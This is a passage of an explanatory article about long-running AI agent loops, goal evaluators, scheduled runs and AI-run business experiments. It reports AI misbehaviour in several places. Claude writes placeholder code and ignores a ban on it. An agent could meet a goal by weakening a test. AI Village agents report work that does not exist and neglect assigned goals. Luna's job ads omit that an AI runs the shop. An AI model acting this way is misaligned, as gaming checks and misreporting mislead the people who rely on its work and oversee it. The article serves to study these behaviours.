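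A long run, unlike a seven-step one, can also lose the user's early instructions. Every prompt, reply and tool result stays in the context, which has a maximum size. As the context fills up, the SDK replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation. If a user begins by telling the agent to leave one folder alone, that restriction could be gone hours later. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a project file, which the harness sends with every request.

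Runs of several hours are no longer unusual. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data, puts it at about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Models have improved since then, and measuring them has become harder. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that its test suite had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models' abilities.

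### How errors add up over a long run

Longer runs give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 50 steps about 61% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 50 steps succeed | 100 steps succeed | Steps until success falls to 50% |
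|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Under the formula, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, an agent would still need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

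Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to intuition, since it assumes that reliability stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Observations undermine both assumptions. If an agent edits the wrong line while repairing the three tests, the next test run still fails, and the harness adds that failure to the context. The agent's next step then depends on its earlier error, so the steps aren't independent. The agent can also undo the edit and still complete the repair.

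Repairing even some of its errors makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If an agent made errors on 1% of its steps and repaired 55% of those errors, its rate of fatal errors would fall to 0.45% per step. Its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 64%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take.

Mistakes in earlier steps can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per round and asked for the running total. The models got no feedback on wrong totals. Most had almost perfect accuracy in the first round, but even the best in the initial test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds. The researchers then edited the earlier answers to vary the number of mistakes. Models made more new mistakes when their history contained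 more of them, and larger models had the same problem.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate in round 100 after a history full of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432, while models answering without written reasoning failed beyond about six. Adding numbers is much simpler than repairing software, but the results suggest that one cause of compounding error has weakened since 2022.

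But reasoning is a poor substitute for outside evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites the finding that models correcting themselves without an external check don't reliably become more accurate and may become less so. A failed test or an error message gives the model evidence it can use to correct its work.

### How often agents recover

The most detailed evidence on recovery comes from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop software. Two language models marked the errors and whether the agent later corrected each one, and three researchers checked every label. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake one step later and had the airline's site open again after three more steps.

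Agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in the desktop group, which also included some browser tasks, and from 32.8% of 201 errors in the web group. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although one took 78. The groups are hard to compare because they used different models and harnesses. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries.

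Newer models recovered from errors more often. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Small models can be much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use and found that the model later corrected only 18.74% of its faulty steps.

In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably produce both more recoveries and more successes, so these figures don't measure the benefit of recovery itself. They do show that an agent can visibly correct itself and still fail, which matters to anyone deciding whether to step in.

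Some errors are difficult to reverse even after the agent notices them. Deleting a file or sending a message changes the environment, and the agent may have based later steps on the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving matching copies of the context and the environment during a run. The agent can then return to an earlier point and keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks, but it works only in an environment that the harness controls and can restore, so it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

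Success rates across whole tasks also depart from the simple formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted METR's results reasonably well. In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is a model's 50% time horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

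`success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)`

A constant failure rate corresponds to *k* = 1, but the estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6. With *k* = 0.6, the formula gives a success rate of about 20% on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, it gives 84%, compared with 93%. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and worse on short ones.

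Recovery from errors could produce this pattern, but so could a mixture of tasks. If some tasks are easy for a model and others nearly impossible, whatever their length, its success rate will fall more slowly as tasks get longer. The data are also too thin to show how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time, which is what matters most for leaving it unattended. Ord compares two curves that fit the results about equally well, and their estimates of this length differ by a factor of 20.

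### What stays with the person

In a ReAct loop, the model picks each step and decides when to stop and reply, but the loop can't choose its own task. The researchers supplied every question, household job and shopping request in the 2022 experiments, and a developer supplies the prompt in the Agent SDK. The loop starts when a person or a program sends that prompt, and after the final reply it does nothing until another prompt arrives. A separate setting determines whether a tool call needs someone's approval.

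Judging the result also remains outside the loop. The 2022 benchmarks had answer keys, so a script could identify a wrong `finish`, but a user whose tests were failing has no such key. The Agent SDK labels a run "success" when Claude finishes normally, whether or not the repair is correct. Someone still has to read the change and decide whether to accept it or send another prompt. A developer can write an outer loop that makes this check and starts the next turn, but ReAct doesn't provide one.

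## Who decides that the work is finished?

A coding agent's turn ends when the model replies without a tool call, whether it has fixed all three failing tests or has fixed two and paused to report progress. In the second case, the user has to notice that a test still fails and tell the agent to continue. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists messages people type in this situation, such as requests to try the next likely fix or run the benchmark again, and recommends a standing goal for anyone who keeps sending them.

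An agent can also stop when its work only looks complete. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley reports that Claude tended to write minimal or placeholder code when he had it build a new programming language. He blamed training that rewards code for compiling, though he didn't test that explanation. He forbade placeholders, in capital letters, in his prompt. When Claude ignored this, he ran it again to list the placeholders and then to replace them.

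### Prompting an agent from a script

To run the agent again without typing, Huntley used one line of Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Huntley called the technique Ralph, after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum. The line sends the text of a prompt file to Claude Code, waits for the turn to end and sends the same text again. Every round begins with an empty context, so the agent's only information about earlier rounds is in the files they left behind. In the prompt, Huntley tells the agent to read the specifications and a to-do list, pick the most important item, build it, run the tests for that part and update the list. He allows one item per round because he finds that results get worse as the context fills up. He also has the agent write down why each test exists, because it might otherwise delete a test in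 a later round if the purpose is unclear.

This loop has no stop condition. It runs until someone interrupts it or the account reaches a usage limit, so Huntley still decided when the work was finished. He watched for bad patterns in the output, edited the prompt, and often deleted the to-do list and had the agent write another. Some mornings he found code that no longer compiled and had to choose between discarding it and writing new prompts to fix it. Some of the trouble came from his own specification, which gave one keyword two conflicting definitions. He noticed this only after a month of wasted work.

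The evidence for the method is anecdotal. Huntley (2026), in *everything is a ralph loop*, describes a run that found a fault in a feature, fixed it, deployed the fix and checked that it worked. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes a short talk about the loop where someone asked whether the speaker recommended it. The speaker replied only that people should try everything.

Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, repeats a prompt until Claude writes an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or until the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. The model doing the work still decides when to write the phrase, so a user who distrusts its judgement can rely only on the round limit.

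### Four types of loop

*Getting started with loops* (June 2026), by Anthropic's Claude Code team, classifies loops into four types by what starts them and what ends them.

| Loop | Trigger | Stop condition | What the user hands over, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A user's prompt | Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information | The check |
| Goal-based | A user's prompt | Claude meets the goal or reaches a cap on turns | The stop condition |
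| Time-based | A time interval | The user cancels the loop, or the work completes | The trigger |
| Proactive | An event or schedule, with nobody present | Each task ends when it meets its goal; the routine runs until the user turns it off | The prompt |

The last column simplifies a little. In a turn-based loop, the user can write checks for Claude to run, such as opening a changed web page, clicking the new button and looking for errors, but the user still reviews the result and decides what to ask for next. In a goal-based loop, the user writes the condition and hands over only the judgement of whether it has been met. A proactive loop still runs a prompt that a person wrote, perhaps weeks earlier, so "proactive" describes how the work starts and doesn't mean that the system chose the work.

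Users can also put one loop inside another. In the team's example, a timer starts a run every hour to look for bug reports in a chat channel, and a goal keeps that run going until Claude has dealt with every report it found. For each bug, several agents try three solutions in parallel, and another agent judges the solutions.

### How Claude Code judges a goal

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the goal-based loop. The user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the harness immediately starts a turn with the condition as the instruction. When the turn ends, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model, which is Haiku by default on Anthropic's own service. This model, the evaluator, returns one of three verdicts with a short reason.

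If the verdict is "not yet met", the harness starts another turn with the reason as guidance for Claude. If it is "met", the harness clears the goal and returns control to the user. The evaluator returns the third verdict, "impossible", when it judges that nothing could satisfy the condition, for example because the condition names a test file that doesn't exist. The harness then clears the goal and records a failure.

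The loop can also stop when the evaluator hasn't ended it. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, the harness prints a warning and returns control to the user, but leaves the goal set so that evaluation resumes after the user's next prompt. This stops two models from exchanging text to no purpose, but it wouldn't stop an agent that keeps running the same failing command, because each attempt uses a tool.

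Some errors clear the goal because only the user can fix them: expired login details that Claude Code manages itself, an empty credit balance, a model that is no longer available, or a context so full that summarising can't make room. The goal stays active after a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server.

When a turn ends while a command or subagent is still running in the background, the harness postpones the evaluation. After 30 minutes, the harness has Claude check whether the job is stuck. In an open session, the harness can start a turn by itself for this check, up to three times before waiting for the user. Earlier versions of Claude Code had no such limit.

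A user can add a limit to the condition, such as stopping after 20 turns. The evaluator judges the limit from the conversation, as it does the rest of the condition, so it relies on Claude to report progress toward the limit. A developer who needs a firm limit should set it in software, as with the caps on rounds and spending in Anthropic's Agent SDK.

### What the evaluator can't check

The evaluator reads the conversation, including the output of the tools Claude has called, and can't run commands or open files itself. It can read the results of the three tests if Claude ran them, but it can't check whether they pass if Claude only wrote that they should.

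The wording of the condition therefore decides how much evidence Claude has to produce. A user with three failing tests might type this:

`/goal the login code works properly`

Or the user might type something longer:

`/goal a full run of test/auth exits with code 0, and git diff main shows no change to any file in test/auth, or stop after 10 turns`

A program returns an exit code of 0 when it ends without an error, and the `git diff` command lists what has changed since the main version of the code. Even if the evaluator reads the conversation accurately, the two conditions could lead to very different verdicts.

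| What the conversation contains | Vague condition | Specific condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reran two of the tests and reports that login works | Could count as met | Not yet met, because there is no full test run |
| All tests pass, but Claude deleted a check from one of them | Could count as met | Not yet met, because a test file has changed |
| All tests pass, and the test files are unchanged | Probably met, though the evaluator might ask for more | Met |

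The vague condition can also keep the agent working after it should have stopped, because an evaluator can always find another requirement for login code to work properly. Anthropic advises users to name a measurable end state, the command that proves it, and anything that must not change along the way. Without the ban on changing test files, for example, the agent could quickly meet the condition by weakening a test.

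Even a careful condition covers only what it mentions. Addy Osmani, a programmer who runs between five and ten agents a day, points out in *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026) that the evaluator judges only whether the transcript satisfies the user's rules, not whether the work is good. He gives the example of an agent that concludes a page loads quickly because it measured only the desktop version, when the user cares about phones. To check quality, he uses a separate reviewing agent and then looks at the code himself.

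Repeated judging adds a risk of its own. Suppose that each time the evaluator looks at unfinished work, it wrongly returns "met" with probability *f*, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it ends the job too early at some point in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If each check has a 2% chance (*f*) of ending the work early, 20 checks have about a 33% chance of doing so. The evaluator should make far fewer errors when judging a printed test result than when judging a claim about quality, which is another reason to write conditions that a command can check. Anthropic's guide doesn't give an error rate for the evaluator.

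Claude Code users can avoid the problem for anything a script can test by using a Stop hook, a check that the harness runs whenever Claude finishes a turn. For the failing tests, the hook's script would run the whole test folder itself and send Claude back to work if anything failed, so the result wouldn't depend on what Claude had chosen to run. A hook takes more effort to write than a one-sentence goal, and it applies to every session its settings file covers, while a goal lasts only for the current one. According to Anthropic, a hook can also use a Claude model for conditions that need judgement.

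### How Codex judges a goal

OpenAI added a goal command to Codex on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described it as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. The command was experimental at first. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported its general release on 21 May in the Codex app, command-line tool and code editor extension.

In Codex, the model that does the work also decides whether it is done. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the goal text is both the first prompt and the completion criteria. After a turn, if the thread is idle and the user hasn't queued another message, the harness sends a prompt that restates the goal and requires Codex to check it against evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output before marking it complete. 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* reproduces this prompt, which includes instructions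 to keep the full objective and not to redefine success as a smaller or easier task.

The audit is an instruction, so its quality depends on how well the model follows it. OpenAI says a goal shouldn't count as complete merely because the model believes it is probably done. Yet OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex stops when it is "confident" it has reached the stopping condition, and describes a goal as a background task that users don't need to monitor. Users must therefore place a lot of trust in the model's confidence, particularly when there is no test to check the result.

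| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges completion | A second, smaller model | The working model |
| Can the judge run tests? | No | Yes |
| Limit on length | A clause in the condition, which the evaluator interprets | An optional token budget, which the harness tracks |
| No tool calls | The loop halts after several such turns | One such turn prevents the next automatic one |
| No way forward | The evaluator can rule the goal impossible | The working model can mark the goal blocked |

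The token budget is a firmer limit than a clause in a condition. When Codex reaches it, the model is supposed to stop substantive work, summarise its progress and obstacles, and name a useful next step. The goal's status becomes "budget-limited", which OpenAI distinguishes from "complete". Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal. The model can't declare itself blocked until the same obstacle has recurred for at least three goal turns in a row, according to the copy of the tool description on CSDN, a Chinese programming site.

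Claude Code's evaluator judges a repair it didn't write, but it can't run tests on it. Codex can rerun the tests, but it is judging its own work, and Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, considers models far too lenient when they do that. This concern applies most to goals that no command can check, because a failed test gives Codex outside evidence of a mistake.

OpenAI's own demonstration used a goal of that kind. Codex had to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about trading strategies based on neural networks. It had to attempt every headline result and finish with a report that separated what it had reproduced, what it had only approximated and what it couldn't repeat. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations, matched a reference price and trained new versions of the strategies. It couldn't repeat the original experiments exactly because the paper doesn't include the random seeds,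 simulated training data or saved models. If the goal had been simply to reproduce the paper, Codex would have had to decide for itself whether a close match was good enough.

### Starting with nobody present

A goal lets an agent continue work that a person started. A timer or event starts the work without a person, which makes a bad result easier to miss.

Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a prompt within an open session. For example, `/loop 5m` followed by a request to fix failing tests runs that request every five minutes. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* explains that the loop continues until the user cancels it or seven days pass, a limit meant for forgotten loops. A user who leaves out the interval also lets Claude decide when to run the prompt again and when to stop. After each round, Claude picks a delay of between one minute and one hour based on what it found, or it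 can end the loop if it judges the task complete.

`/loop` runs on the user's computer, so it stops when the computer is off. Anthropic's routines, which it now calls scheduled tasks, run in the cloud and keep going. A timer can start a run at most once an hour. GitHub events can also start runs, but Anthropic caps them per hour and drops any above the cap, so some failures in a busy repository may never start a run.

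Suppose a company's monitoring program starts a Claude task whenever the nightly tests fail and sends the error log with it. According to Anthropic, the log arrives labeled as untrusted data, in case someone has hidden instructions in it. Claude treats the log as background unless the saved prompt includes an instruction to investigate it. Claude then works on its own branch, and a person can open the finished run to review the changes.

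The status "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. If the network settings blocked a download that the repair needed and Claude gave up, the run could still count as a success with all three tests failing, and only the transcript would show the problem. According to the earlier documentation, Anthropic's cloud runs would have no approval prompts, but the current version lists several cases in which a run stops and waits for a person.

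Codex has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Automations* describes standalone automations, which start afresh each time, and thread automations, which return to the same conversation. If a standalone run has something to report, Codex puts it in an inbox called Triage; otherwise, Codex archives it. This spares the user empty reports, but if Codex overlooks a fault, the user may not see the run unless they change the inbox filter to show every run. OpenAI recommends testing the prompt by hand first and reviewing the first few results. For thread automations, it also advises users to specify when Codex should stop or ask for help.

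### Designing loops instead of writing prompts

By mid-2026 some prominent developers were arguing that programmers should stop prompting agents directly. Osmani quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who said "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents", and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said "My job is to write loops". Cherny's employer sells Claude Code, but Osmani reached a similar view from using both Claude Code and Codex. He defines loop engineering as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent.

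One of Osmani's loops starts every morning. An agent reads the previous day's test failures, the open issues and the recent changes, and writes its findings to a file. For each finding worth pursuing, a second agent drafts a fix in its own copy of the code and a third reviews it. The loop then opens a pull request, or leaves the problem in an inbox for Osmani if it can't handle it. The file also records what the agents have tried, so the next morning's run can continue from there. Osmani designed the loop once and doesn't prompt the individual steps.

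The gain is easiest to see in repetitive work with a written rule. Osmani's open-source project was receiving as many as 80 or 90 pull requests a day. The project doesn't accept translations, because he can't maintain text in languages he doesn't speak, so a scheduled agent can close translation pull requests without much judgement. His looser goals, such as making a page load 50% faster, have had mixed results. He advises against goals like making a design "good", which give an agent no way to tell when to stop.

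Neither Osmani nor the Claude Code team compares loops with ordinary prompting on the same tasks, so the case for loops rests on experience. Their cost is easier to estimate. A loop that runs every five minutes would start 288 turns a day, and 2,016 in the seven days before it expires, even if nothing needed fixing. Anthropic recommends matching the interval to how often the thing being watched changes. It also recommends trying a small part of a large job first, because some of its workflows can start hundreds of agents. The evaluator adds little to the cost, since it is a small model and Claude's own turns use most of the tokens. In one sample goal, Osmani limits waste by telling Claude to give up after two consecutive turns without a measurable improvement.

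Separate copies of the code let many agents work at once without overwriting one another, but Osmani still has to read what they produce, and he usually runs no more than about five at a time. He once asked an agent to find features that competing projects had and his lacked, and to draft them. He read its research, skimmed the code and almost published the changes. When he looked more closely, he found that they would have made the project much more complicated for little benefit. He now delegates documentation and checks of test coverage fairly freely, but closely watches anything involving logins, security or money.

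## Does any system set its own goals?

Osmani's morning loop chooses which faults are worth fixing, but Osmani told it where to look and what to do with its findings. People use "sets its own goals" to mean three different things, and whether the phrase describes a system like this depends on the meaning.

Almost every agent chooses subgoals, which are steps toward a goal that someone gave it. An agent told to make failing tests pass might decide to repair a function that reads dates first. A system may also choose tasks under a standing mandate, which is an instruction to carry out an ongoing responsibility. For example, an agent told to maintain a software project might notice an outdated library and decide to replace it. Finally, a system might choose a goal that nobody assigned, as the first agent would if it ignored the tests and worked on a project of its own.

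### Tracing an action back to an instruction

You can tell these apart in a real system by asking what one of its actions was for, then what that purpose served, and so on until you reach an instruction a person wrote, such as a prompt or a settings file. If the system could finish carrying out that instruction, it was choosing subgoals. If it could follow the instruction indefinitely and the instruction doesn't mention the task it was doing, the system chose that task under a standing mandate.

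Sometimes an agent's activity doesn't trace back to any instruction. The agent may have a goal of its own, or it may have made a mistake, and its operator can find out by correcting it. An agent that misread its instructions should drop the activity once the correction is in its context. If it carries on at the expense of the assigned work, it is pursuing something its operator didn't supply. The correction has to stay in the context during this check, because agents running for days often lose track of what people told them. Even then, persistence doesn't show that the model wants anything, since a habit left over from training could produce the same behavior.

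### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Two open-source programs from spring 2023 gave many people the impression that AI systems had begun to direct themselves. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI, which was little more than a hundred lines of code. The user supplied an objective and a first task. In the sample settings these were to solve world hunger and to develop a task list. In outline, the program was:

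```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task = remove the first item from tasks
    result = model(objective, task, related earlier results)
    save result
    tasks = tasks + model(objective, result, tasks)   (create new tasks)
    tasks = model(objective, tasks)                   (rank them)
```

BabyAGI called the model three times each round. The first call carried out the task at the top of the list, the second proposed new tasks based on the result, and the third put the list in order. The model wrote its own to-do list, so by the test above BabyAGI chose subgoals, but every prompt repeated the user's objective and the code fixed the order of the calls.

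It also had no good way to finish. The ranking prompt told the model not to remove any tasks, so the list shrank only when the program carried one out. If each round creates *k* new tasks on average, the length of the list after *n* rounds is

*L* = 1 + *n*(*k* − 1)

With three new tasks per round, 41 tasks are waiting after 20 rounds. The first version also had no tools, so it could only produce text. If the task was to contact a charity, it could write a paragraph about contacting one, and that paragraph would count as progress in the next call. The program had no outside feedback to show that it was making no real progress.

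AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, gave a model access to tools. The user typed a name, a role and up to five goals. In each round, the model wrote its reasoning, a plan, some criticism of the plan and one command, such as searching the web or saving a file. By default, the user had to approve every command. An optional continuous mode removed the approvals, and the project's instructions warned that it might run forever. But runs often stalled. The standard version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so earlier steps dropped out of the prompt and the program had to retrieve them from saved text. When it retrieved the wrong ones, the model repeated earlier searches. A vague goal made this worse, because the model could always generate another research question.

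In both programs, a person still made most of the important decisions. They wrote the objective, started the run, paid for the model calls and could stop the program from the keyboard. The main change since then is that agents work better between the start and end of a run. Models can now read far more text, and developers train them to call tools and recover from errors. Creating and ranking tasks are now largely part of the agent's ordinary loop instead of separate steps. Huntley's looped agent, for example, reads and rewrites a to-do file as it works, and runs tests that give it the outside evidence BabyAGI lacked.

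### OpenClaw's wake-ups

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, the developer Osmani quotes on designing loops, created it. A feature called the heartbeat lets OpenClaw act without a message by waking it on a timer, every 30 minutes by default or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Unlike in most scheduled runs, the default prompt doesn't name a task. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it has the model read a checklist file if one exists, follow it strictly, avoid reviving old tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a set phrase if nothing needs attention.

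How much the model decides depends on that file. If the user has written a checklist there, such as looking for urgent email and upcoming meetings, the model works through it. If the file exists but is blank, the harness skips the wake-up to save money. If the file is missing, perhaps because the user has never heard of it, the wake-up goes ahead and "the model decides what to do".

The model can also edit the checklist when the user asks it to. The documentation includes an optional line that users can add to the wake-up prompt, instructing the model to replace a stale checklist with a better one. The model can then write the instructions for its own future wake-ups. After a few revisions, the list might contain nothing the user asked for, although the user authorised the revisions.

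OpenClaw users set how often the agent wakes up and during which hours, and they can turn wake-ups off by setting the interval to zero. The model decides when each wake-up is finished. Users also pay for the tokens, and the bill can be large. OpenClaw estimates that a wake-up carrying the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day at 48 wake-ups. A wake-up that starts with a fresh context uses only 2,000 to 5,000. By default, the agent doesn't send the outcome to any messaging app, so users may not notice what it has been doing.

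There is little public evidence about what the wake-ups achieve. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of this kind of system, notes a lack of data on how agents fail when they run continuously and can change their own files. It also reports that Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. The count suggests that people adopted such agents quickly, but it doesn't show whether an agent or its owner chose what the agent posted.

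### A shop with instructions to make a profit

Project Vend offers much better evidence, because the people running it published the losses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a checkout tablet. They nicknamed the agent Claudius. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine and had to "generate profits from it" by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

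According to Anthropic, Claudius decided everything else, including what to stock, what to charge, when to restock and how to answer customers, who messaged it on Slack. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius began stocking "specialty metal items". Nobody had told it to sell metal, but doing so fell under its mandate to sell popular products. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler.

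The shop lost money. Claudius priced metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Claudius had trouble remembering things over long periods, so it may have relapsed because it lost the correction, not because it had an aim of its own. In *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, Anthropic instead suspects that many of the mistakes happened because training had made the models eager to help, so they ran the business like a friend who wanted to be nice. If so, training gave the models a second goal that often overrode the written goal of profit.

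The second phase used newer models, better tools and fixed procedures for checking prices and delivery times. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The researchers also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash. Cash and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Nobody had assigned that either, but more forceful prompts eventually stopped it, which suggests that two similar models were drifting more than pursuing a goal.

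People kept more control in this phase than the idea of an AI-run business implies. Claudius could not pay for anything, so a person checked every purchase. An employee stopped the agents from signing a contract for the future delivery of onions, which US law forbids. When Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, the project's overseers took back control. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and they found ways to get free items from Claudius.

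### From the office fridge to the high street

Andon Labs has since tried the same thing with larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. The company announced that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space (quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

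Accounts differ on how much Luna does alone. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson described the company's AI-run businesses as having no human decision-makers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consulting a "Board" when it gets stuck. The post is the model's own account, and models often misreport what they have done.

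The one decision with a detailed public record, a dismissal, followed a human prompt. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Next Web's conclusion that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt goes too far, since Luna interviewed applicants by phone, offered some of them jobs after a single call, and chose not to mention in its job advertisements that an AI ran the shop. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages, so the staff don't depend on Luna's judgement alone.

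A café in Stockholm has done worse. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. About a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including some setup costs. It was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The café can stay open only while someone else is willing to fund it, so Andon Labs can end the project by withdrawing the money as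 well as by switching off the agent.

### Agents with instructions to choose

The AI Village comes closest to letting agents choose their own goals freely. It is a public experiment by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a shared group chat. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents working eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks. Every few weeks, the organisers let each agent pick its own goal.

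Even then, the organisers gave the agents a good deal of direction. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) documents the October 2025 round, in which the organisers ruled out documents and spreadsheets and told the agents not to report supposed software bugs. One agent made a series of generative artworks, and another tried to build a program that fetched NASA's astronomy picture of the day. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a policy document on AI ethics despite the rule against documents. The organisers also had to keep reminding the agents to work instead of waiting.

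AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) covers a later round, in February 2026. This time the organisers asked for "something new and different" and urged the agents not to sleep, wait or monitor. Many agents chose projects about the Village itself, including a handbook, a directory of its websites and a timeline of its history, which grew from 276 to 487 events in two days. A newly arrived agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 52 essays, mainly on how agents coordinate. Some of the reported work didn't exist. One agent announced that it had published a section of the handbook, but the upload had failed. AI Digest warns that its summary of the week, which a model wrote, may contain errors.

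Nobody assigned the essays or the timeline, but the organisers did assign the task of choosing a project, set a deadline for choosing and gave prompts to continue. In the case of the essays, the organisers' message explains why the agent picked a project at all, but not why it picked that one.

AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that GPT-5 and o3 neglected their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. Of these cases, this comes closest to a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it. But a habit from training seems the more likely explanation, since a model that has learned to produce tidy records may treat another spreadsheet as progress toward almost any goal.

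The table sets out who made each decision in the cases with a standing mandate or a free choice.

| Decision | OpenClaw wake-ups | Project Vend | Andon Market | AI Village, free-choice weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the mandate | User, or OpenClaw's developers if there is no checklist | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | AI Digest, which left the goal to each agent |
| Started the work | Timer, at an interval the user can change | Often a customer's message | Andon Labs opened the project; Luna starts many daily tasks | AI Digest |
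| Picked the next step | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Permitted actions | User, through settings and connected accounts | A person, for every purchase in the second phase | Luna for routine spending; people for the dismissal | AI Digest, through the accounts it provided |
| Decided when to stop | Model for each wake-up; user for the schedule | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | AI Digest |
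| Paid | User | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | AI Digest |
| Could switch it off | User | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | AI Digest |

### Does a vague mandate amount to the same thing?

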